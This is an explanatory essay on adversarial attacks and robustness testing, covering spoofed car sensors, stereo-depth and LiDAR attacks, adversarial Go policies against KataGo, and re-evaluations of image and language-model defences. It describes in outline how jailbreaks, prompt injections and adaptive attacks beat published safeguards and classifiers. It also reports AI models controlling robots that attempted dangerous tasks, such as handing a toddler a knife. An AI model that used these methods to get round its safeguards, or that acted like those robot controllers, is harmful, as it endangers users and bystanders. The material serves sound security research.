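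Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that any attack fooled had it. The cars' networks probably also differ from the public ones in ways that matter, but nobody outside the companies can check. The estimate may also make hiding a sign look harder than it is, because it multiplies probabilities as if successive views of the sign were independent. Stickers that fool a car at one moment are more likely to fool it at the next.

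Laboratory results on signs therefore can't be scaled down by a fixed factor to predict results for cars, because a modest error rate per frame may be serious for a fake sign, while even a high one may mean almost nothing for a hidden sign. SIB's fake signs had an estimated success rate of 87.6% when the network was known and 64.2% when it wasn't. Wang and colleagues tried only hidden signs on the cars, so fake signs, which their own analysis suggests are easier, remain untested there.

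Ordinary driving would hardly ever present these computed patterns. But it could reveal a drawback of the car's memory, because the car may retain any brief misreading that registers as a sign, whatever caused it, until it passes the spot.

### Distance from two cameras

Sign attacks exploit the network's interpretation of a picture that the camera recorded accurately. Distance measurement can go wrong earlier. A stereo camera takes two pictures side by side, and a near object shifts more between them than a far one:

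distance = f × B / s

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses in metres and s is the shift in pixels. If f × B is 100, an object that shifts by 10 pixels is 10 metres away. To find the shift, software has to match a spot in one picture to the same spot in the other. If the object has a repeating pattern, several spots match almost equally well. The software would put the object at 20 metres if it chose a spot that implies a shift of 5 pixels, or at 6.7 metres if it chose one that implies 15.

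Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns, without adversarial machine learning. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras are calibrated and how they sample a scene into pixels, both of which can affect the matching. On the ZED2, a popular commercial camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The systems they attacked also included a second commercial camera.

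The attack worked on the study's three neural networks and on two widely used classical matching algorithms. The classical algorithms follow fixed rules and don't learn from examples, so a gap in training data can't explain their errors. The networks had a similar weakness. They could in principle have used the rest of the scene to tell which match was right, but evidently they didn't do so reliably.

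Calling this a weakness of the sensor is a useful simplification, but the two pictures may well contain enough information to find the right match, for instance at the edges of the pattern, even though the software chooses the wrong one. Existing defences had not worked. *Illusion of Depth* proposes a software fix that compares how similar the competing matches are and suppresses distances that look unreliable.

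According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers changed the classical algorithms to recognise repeating patterns and avoid the wrong match. They also modified the neural models instead of just training them on more examples of troublesome patterns. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, wanted to remove the cause, which seems right because the classical and neural methods make the same error.

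In a real driving test, projecting a pattern onto the back of a vehicle for half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving system. The team demonstrated the attack at speeds of up to 40 km/h only in a simulator. An obstacle that seems too close causes needless braking, which endangers the traffic behind. One that seems too far away could cause a collision, though the braking test doesn't demonstrate that.

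Ordinary road testing could have encountered this kind of input by chance. Rampazzi points out that "these things can also happen naturally", and the University of Florida gives the stripes of a fence as an example. A fence is unlikely to produce exactly the error an attacker wants, but it can still produce an error. Testers might not notice, because a wrong distance doesn't always make the car behave oddly. To catch the error, they would have to compare the camera's estimates with an independent measurement.

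### Scratches on the camera cover

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes another way to change an estimated distance, by putting scratched glass in front of the camera. In a test on a commercial stereo camera, scratched glass over one lens made the combined distance estimate wrong, even though the other lens was clear. With clean covers on both lenses, the camera had given a stable distance close to the true one.

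The researchers also tried to repair the system with image enhancement, but none of the methods they tested removed the effect. In daytime tests, two defences left roughly 30–45% of the distance error and required considerable processing. Adding scratches to the training data didn't solve the problem either. The attack worked again when the researchers designed new scratches, not covered by the training, to fool the retrained model.

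Camera covers get scratched and dirty in normal use, so a fleet of test cars will encounter many that are worn. The scratches in the paper, however, were found by searching for ones that shift the estimated distance in a chosen direction. Fleet tests could therefore measure how much error ordinary wear causes without ever including the worst case.

### False laser returns

A LiDAR scanner measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. An attacker can shine a laser at the scanner to fake reflections from nonexistent objects or drown out real reflections. Wang and colleagues class these as attacks on sensors, whereas their own tests target the software that interprets a picture.

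False signals often have to fool both the sensor and the network. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found that adding false points blindly did not make a driving system's network report an obstacle. When they chose the points to suit the network, they succeeded about 75% of the time. They tested the effect on driving only in simulation, where the attack could make a car brake suddenly or fail to move.

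Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, tested spoofing attacks on real vehicles. Their attack on a car travelling at 60 km/h removed objects from the scanner's view at least 96% of the time. They also attacked a vehicle while popular autonomous driving software was controlling it. These results address the objection that an attacker couldn't keep a laser on a moving target, but they don't establish that every scanner or commercial car is vulnerable.

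Road testing would almost certainly not produce this input. Test cars may pick up stray pulses from other vehicles' scanners, but those pulses aren't aimed at the car and don't follow it down the road while hiding an obstacle. Developers have to stage the attack to learn how a car responds.

### Robots tested in text and then given arms

General-purpose AI models now control some robots directly, choosing movements from camera images. Much of their testing still uses text. A developer asks the model to do something dangerous and checks that it declines. A model that passes may still fail to recognise the same danger in a picture.

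In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, each described in text and also simulated. The models nearly always behaved well in text. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the results don't estimate how often a household robot would do this. But nobody was attacking the models, and an ordinary home trial could have included the same scenes.

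*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) made a similar comparison with a real two-armed robot. It gave models five unsafe tasks in text, in simulation and on the robot, and concluded that their refusals in text did not carry over to robot control.

The RoboSpoof test, from November 2026, also changed what the robot sees. The Russian news report *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes how researchers gave five models control of a real robot with two arms and three cameras. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. After each movement the model received new pictures and decided what to do next.

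All five tasks were dangerous, and the right response was always to refuse. They included stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster, and making someone a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. The researchers ran the tasks with normal pictures, with blurred ones, and with pictures they had altered to make the scene look harmless. The altered pictures showed the doll as an apple, for example, and the bleach bottle with an ordinary drink label, while the real objects stayed where they were.

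| Pictures sent to the model | Trials | Attempts at the dangerous task | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 300 | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 300 | 263 | 88% |
| Altered to look harmless | 300 | 291 | 97% |

Gemini 4 Argon attempted the task in only 45% of trials with blurred pictures, while the other four models did so in 97–100%. With altered pictures, it attempted the task in 85% of trials. If each model had the same number of trials, Gemini 4 Argon accounts for all nine altered-picture trials without an attempt, and the other models attempted the task every time.

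The 97% result for the altered pictures is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. When the picture shows an apple and a knife, the model's input contains no evidence of danger, so better training in refusal couldn't fix this. The attacker would also need to control the video feed, which is a strong assumption, and the remedy is to protect the feed or check it against another sensor.

Blur is different because a model can detect that a picture is blurred. It could stop and ask for a clearer view, but in most trials the models carried on. In the knife task, most models refused to stab the doll when they could see it clearly, but with blurred pictures they attempted to stab it in 85% of trials. Blur also does not require an attacker, since a smudged lens or poor focus can degrade a picture in a similar way. Ordinary robot trials would probably include such conditions eventually, but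 perhaps not at the same time as a dangerous request.

These percentages measure attempts, not injuries. The bottles and cups were empty and the electrical outlet was not live. A separate AI model judged whether each run counted as an attempt, and the researchers didn't check where the objects ended up.

Antipov reports that the researchers want robots to have safeguards that stop them when they can't see well enough, even if the user insists. RoboSpoof could not show whether such a safeguard worked well, because a robot that refused every request would get a perfect score. Testers would also have to give the robot harmless tasks with the same blurred pictures and count how many it refused, just as they count how often a face lock rejects its owner.

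## Go programs: positions that self-play did not prepare them for

Ordinary driving is a weak test of what an attacker can do to a car, because hardly anyone on the road is trying to fool it. Programs that play the board game Go can be exploited too, even though every opponent they face is trying to win. The best ones have played tens of millions of games against themselves and are far stronger than any human. Researchers trained a program that beat one of them in 97% of games, although the new program loses to amateurs. Three kinds of repair failed against retrained versions of the attack.

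### How a Go program chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins. There are about 10^172 possible positions.

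KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began. Its neural network takes a position as input and gives two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then searches ahead. It follows a line of plausible moves to a position it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a visit. At each of its own turns in the line, KataGo picks the move with the highest value of

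average estimate + α × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position, and α is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and N is 100. A move with an average estimate of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits scores 0.68. A move with an average estimate of 0.5, a probability of 0.3 and 9 visits scores 0.80, so the search tries that one next. But if the network gives a move a probability of 0.001, the second term adds at most 0.01, and the search may not visit the move for a long time. More visits therefore correct many of the network's mistakes, but the network also influences which moves get visited.

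KataGo learns by self-play, playing both sides of each game. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the search results and its estimates match the game outcomes. The improved network then plays the next games. The version that became the main target had learned from about 57 million self-play games.

### Why winning looked like evidence of reliability

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They estimated that KataGo played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it used more than 128 visits per move. It was stronger than ELF OpenGo, an older program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

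There was also a theoretical reason for confidence, since idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In self-play, an opponent of equal strength punishes each mistake, and training then corrects it. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they later found.

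There had been some warning in 2016, when an earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts that AlphaGo lost the fourth game after making an error following Lee's unexpected 78th move. But Lee was one of the world's best players and was playing strong Go, and nearly all the evidence about these programs came from opponents who were trying to play well. Good players rarely produce certain positions, so those positions were rare both in KataGo's training and in the matches that measured its strength.

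### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, which could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It had gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and see the outputs but could not see the parameters. KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary trained. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, starting with weak early versions of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its searches.

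Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by reaching positions in which KataGo passed too early. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, one move before it lost by 86. But with the same method of search, the adversary won only 15% of games once KataGo had 8 visits per move, and a rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

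Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with that rule in place. The table gives this adversary's results against KataGo without the rule. The adversary always used 600 visits per move, and its training took 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
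| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker played only 50 games at that setting, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is remarkable against such a strong player. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

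### Groups that form a loop

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a group that forms a loop around some of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounding the loop from outside and capturing it. KataGo's network typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture. A human of KataGo's usual strength would easily see the danger and save the group.

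David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network may count the same liberties several times when a group forms a loop. To estimate whether a group is safe, the network combines information from all the group's stones by passing it between neighbouring points. In a loop, the information may return to its starting point without the network detecting that it has already counted it. The network would then treat a group in danger as very safe. Wang and colleagues found that changing a single stone to break a loop could greatly alter KataGo's estimate, even when the change hardly affected the real state of the game. This is good evidence that the loop causes the error, but it doesn't confirm Wu's account of how.

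The adversary is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. On a public Go server it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. The Elo rating system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, can't represent this. If a player wins a share w of its games, the system puts it ahead by

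400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

points. For w = 0.973, the lead is about 620 points. On the games in the table alone, the adversary would rank far above KataGo, which ranks far above every human, including the novice who beat the adversary. A single number for strength therefore doesn't put a limit on how badly a program can do against a particular opponent.

People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on the same server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones, a handicap that would almost never leave a human professional losing. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a discussion on a Go forum, mentions a 5-kyu player, well below expert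 level, who also reported a successful attempt.

The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Even so, the best human players almost never beat these programs, and other people have since used loops to beat both. Other programs therefore share KataGo's weakness, although an attack works best when the attacker can practise on the target.

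### Three repairs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of closing the gap. In the first, KataGo's developer added positions from known attacks to the training games. For the second, the researchers alternated nine times between training a defender and training an attacker. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of network.

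In the table, "compute" is the computing power used to train the attacker, as a share of that used to train the defender. It includes the training of any earlier attacker that the attacker started from. Every attacker used 600 visits per move. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Compute | Attacker's win rate |
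|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained, loop | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained, loop | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained, loop | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, "gift" | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained, loop | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained, loop | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker, loop | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
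| After nine rounds | Final attacker, loop | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained, loop | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained, loop | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| New kind of network | Original, loop | 512 | 393% | 2.5% |
| New kind of network | Retrained, loop | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

### Adding known attacks to training

In December 2022, Wu spent several hours choosing positions that showed the loop attack in progress, and KataGo began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from them. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. By May 2023, the original adversary, which had won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, won none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. If Wu had tested only against that adversary, he could reasonably have concluded that the problem was solved.

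Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the repaired networks, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops. Tseng and colleagues did the same with the networks of December 2023, after a full year of the extra training. They also found the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve a loop. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This is odd because KataGo trained under that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

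In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks. By May, the loop attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues retrained an older adversary against the May network, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits with a larger, more elongated loop. The retraining used about 0.7% as much computing power as KataGo's whole training, or 9% when the adversary's earlier training is included.

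### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions came from a few attacks, whereas Tseng and colleagues trained against many over nine rounds. In each round, they first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the improved defender.

With 256 visits, the defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training against, and it could still beat earlier attackers. It had become slightly weaker at ordinary Go, by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, but was still far better than any human. But the final attacker, which the defender never trained against, won 42% of games when the defender had 65,536 visits.

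All nine attackers used loops, which differed mainly in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a human defender. In most of the attacks, an amateur could capture the stones inside the loop before the loop itself was in danger.

A real attacker would not have copies of all the intermediate defenders, so a fairer test of the repair uses an attacker that had no part in the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues trained two such attackers. The one in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other, which used 9% of the defender's compute, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The defender was harder to beat when it searched more, but the final attacker's success at 65,536 visits shows that workable attacks remained even with that much search.

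### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits it was about as strong as the best humans, and a version using 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals.

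The original adversary, which had never played this new program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand at 65,536 visits, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

The compute figures for this test look very different because the new program was small and took little compute to train. The retrained attacker used 4.67 times as much compute as the defender, mostly because its total includes the compute used to train the original adversary. These results therefore don't show that such programs can be attacked with little compute. The transformer had learned only from its own games and still misjudged loops, which shows that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness.

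In one test on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%. On a board this small, the size of the loop can't explain the error. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite a hybrid of the transformer and convolutional designs that resisted loop positions better than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable.

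### Whether the positions were simply missing

The simplest explanation for KataGo's failures, that it had hardly ever seen a loop, fits the original attack but can't explain the later ones. Loops are rare in normal play, and the explanation also fits how quickly training stopped each known attacker. But KataGo generated about 1.26 billion training examples between December 2022 and May 2024. If 0.08% of them came from games that began from attack positions, that is about a million examples, and the true share was probably higher. The defender in the nine-round experiment met loops in a much larger part of its training and still lost to a slightly different one.

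Human players need far fewer examples. Someone who has learned to beat one loop attack could almost certainly beat the others, because they all depend on the same mistake. The networks seem to have learned several particular kinds of loop without learning the general rule. An input can therefore be effectively new to a network even when its training included many that a person would call the same.

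Tseng and colleagues conclude that defences did not generalise efficiently from the attacks they had seen and that training was not diverse enough. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself has little reason to explore strange positions. If both players misjudge loops in the same way, neither learns to punish the mistake. This is plausible, but they didn't train a comparable program by another method, so the cause could also be something more general about neural networks.

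The researchers still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, but the attacks are hard to find. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took the equivalent of 5,114 days on one V100, an Nvidia chip, compared with 282 days for the defender. They suggest developing ways to find varied attacks with less computation, or training each program against a whole population of different opponents. Another option is to let the defender keep learning while it is in use, so that attackers can no longer practise against a fixed target.

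### What the repairs cost the attacker

*Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, reports that attacks on the defended programs took more computing power to find than attacks on the original KataGo. The evidence for this is strongest when the defender searches deeply. The original adversary took 2,223 chip-days to train and won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, while the one that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 chip-days in total and won 75%. As a share of the computing power used to train KataGo itself, however, the two attacks were similar. Tseng and colleagues estimate 10% for the original attack and 9% for the later one. Their 10% figure relies on a higher estimate of KataGo's training than Wang and colleagues had used.

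The nine-round defence gave little protection at low visit counts. One of the separately trained attackers was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 chip-days of training, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

The repairs also made attacks harder for people, though not consistently. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one loop attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He succeeded with the larger loop on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He could reproduce the gift attack only at one visit and failed repeatedly at 256 and 512.

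KataGo has changed again since these experiments, releasing its own transformer networks by August 2026. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the game-analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary games, where KataGo was already superhuman when the first adversary beat it. Testing whether the new networks also judge loops correctly would require training a new adversary against them, because the old adversaries had already stopped working on networks that were still vulnerable.

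## Published defences that passed their authors' own tests

KataGo's first repair stopped the original adversary completely, but a retrained adversary then won nearly half of its games. Published defences for image classifiers and language models have often passed their first tests and then failed later ones, usually run by other researchers. Three re-evaluations, in 2018, 2020 and 2025, covered a total of 34 published defences. Attacks designed for each defence weakened 32 of them.

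### Why a test score is an upper bound

Researchers usually report a defended image classifier's accuracy under attack. Suppose they run two attacks on 1,000 pictures. Attack A fools the model on 300, leaving 70% accuracy, and attack B fools it on 350, leaving 65%. They might report 65% as the worst case.

But an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given picture. If both attacks work on 150 of the pictures, at least one works on

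300 + 350 − 150 = 500

and accuracy is really no higher than 50%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend calculating the score in this way, with the best attack for each picture.

The model's true robustness is the share of pictures for which no permitted change causes an error. It is at most 50% here, because 500 pictures have already failed, and it could be lower. A third attack that fooled the model on 200 of the remaining pictures would lower the limit to 30%, and no further attack could raise it. A high score may therefore mean that the defence is strong or that the attacks were weak.

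### Nine image defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues studied the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. They excluded two that came with mathematical proofs and attacked the other nine, each under the limits set in its own paper. Six failed completely and one partly. The table gives some of the results, all for attacks that changed each colour value by up to about 8 of 255 steps.

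| Defence | Test pictures | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of colour values | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| "Purifying" the picture with a second network | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. All seven failed defences made the gradient useless. Some included a rounding step, which has no useful gradient, and others added randomness, so the gradient kept changing. The rest used such long calculations that the gradient could become extremely small or extremely large. Standard attacks then failed to find inputs that the network misclassified, although such inputs still existed. Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable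 direction by replacing steps that lacked a useful gradient with smooth approximations and averaging over the randomness.

The researchers who proposed random resizing considered an attack that accounted for many more of the possible random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over those choices reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero.

One warning sign was that the colour-encoding defence scored 80% against an attacker with full access but only 67% against pictures made to fool a different network. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the full-access attack was evidently not working properly. Athalye and colleagues listed this sign and four others, and researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the five. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a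 False Sense of Security*, warned that the list doesn't cover every case and so can't establish that a defence is sound.

The two methods that held up were both forms of adversarial training. One had a claimed accuracy of only 16%, against changes half the size of those in the table. The other, which searches for new attacks throughout training, kept 47% accuracy against full-size changes. It has lasted well, and methods developed from it lead the image scoreboard with about 75% accuracy against changes of the same size.

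### Thirteen more in 2020

One possible lesson from 2018 was that authors should test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did in 2017 and about a third did in 2018, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each based on a different idea, and reported the results for all thirteen. Every defence was weaker than claimed, and most gave no protection.

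One of the thirteen keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the picture make the network's scores change sharply and the gradient becomes unreliable. With adversarial training added, its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of 20 to 40 steps per picture. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps, which didn't help much, and then averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly shifted copies of the picture at each step. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves without the extra defence. The attack used in training had been too weak to find the model's errors, so training had not corrected them.

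Another defence, a detector, reportedly caught 71.4% of adversarial pictures. It looked for traits that common attacks leave behind, such as unusually high confidence in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues made pictures without those traits. The pictures fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of them.

The original tests of a third defence allowed attacks to change each pixel by up to half the range from black to white. Changes that large can turn any picture a uniform grey, so a competent attack should leave a classifier no better than guessing. Yet these attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero, which suggested that they were failing.

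Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences with existing techniques. They attributed the failures to flawed testing, in which authors had reused attacks adapted to an earlier defence, stopped the search too soon, or had the attack maximise a quantity that didn't match success. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Readers therefore have difficulty judging an author's test, since "adaptive" can describe a weekend's work or a month's. An author whose defence has survived several attacks also has less reason than a rival to try another.

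### Twelve language-model defences in 2025

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, users try to get help that the developer wants the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Even when the reported rate is low, a better attacker may achieve a higher one.

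*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences against these attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
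| A hidden check | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

The older attacks on a fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences in the first row, and 2% of the time against one in the second row.

Many authors had tested their defences only on such lists of attacks. A defence can learn to recognise those attacks, or similar ones, without becoming any better at stopping new ones. Other authors had run general-purpose attack programs with little computing power and had not adapted them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice for image classifiers a decade earlier. Image researchers at least had attack programs that worked well and needed little computing power. Automated attacks on language models were slow and unreliable, and skilled people routinely did better. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people succeeded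 in every scenario. On a subset used for comparison, they succeeded in 100% of cases and an automated search in 69%.

These figures show what a determined group can do. The 100% success rate is for hundreds of people combined, so it doesn't predict how often one person would succeed. Nasr and colleagues also placed no real limit on computing power and mostly studied each defence by itself, whereas large companies combine several. They accept that filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers. The rates for different defences aren't comparable, because each defence had its own test.

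The gap between old and new attacks also appears in newer models. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), safety training has largely closed off the well-known fixed attacks, but adaptive ones still work much better. Part of Fable 5's apparent advantage came from refusing to engage more often, which the study distinguishes from robustness. Defences against model inversion have a similar problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that simple adaptive changes let attacks recover substantially more private information despite most of the defences it examined.

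### Standard sets of attacks

One remedy is to test every defence against the same strong attacks. For images, the RobustBench scoreboard does this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, so authors can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models previously considered reliable did significantly worse under AutoAttack.

Language models now have similar tests. On December 1, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index, which includes a test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques. The index also checks that models answer harmless requests.

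A standard set of attacks prevents the crudest testing mistakes, but developers can design defences around it once they know what it contains. According to *Auto-ART*, the field relies on the assumption that a fixed set of attacks represents safety, but has never validated it. If the assumption is false, rankings are valid only until somebody invents a new attack.

The test set-up can also mislead in ways that a stronger attack would not expose. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same, and changed only a piece of text that the defence read while being scored. Depending on that text, the defence had a significant benefit in three of four comparisons or in none.

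### Outside testers and rewards

Outside testers can adapt their attacks without having a stake in the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with leading AI companies to test their models' safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said its testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they had tested.

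Companies also pay people to find failures, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version did well against thousands of hours of attempts to break it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that further testing had found two new classes of weakness in that version. They built replacements and offered rewards for breaking them. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The table counts a failure as high-risk if one method got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

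| System | Attack queries | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries | Methods that worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| First replacement | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cheaper replacement | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |

The first replacement seems to have halved the failure rate, but two failures are too few to be sure. If it were no stronger than the previous generation, it would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. However, the only completely successful attack on it took 100 hours, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four on the previous generation.

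The last row also shows that a reward programme's result depends on who takes part and how long they keep trying. No participant got all eight answers, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version combines several of these ideas, and in more than 1,700 hours of attempts no one found a method that worked on all eight questions. It also disrupted ordinary users less, flagging 0.05% of normal traffic compared with 0.38% for the first version.

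That was in January 2026. On February 17, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Any claim that a defence has withstood attacks should therefore give the date and describe the attackers.

Rewards have continued to grow. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models. Gray Swan uses attacks from its public contests in its own tests, which helps keep its set of attacks up to date. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI raised its top reward to nearly $172,000, but that reward is for exceptional security flaws of any kind.

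### Measuring the attacker's effort

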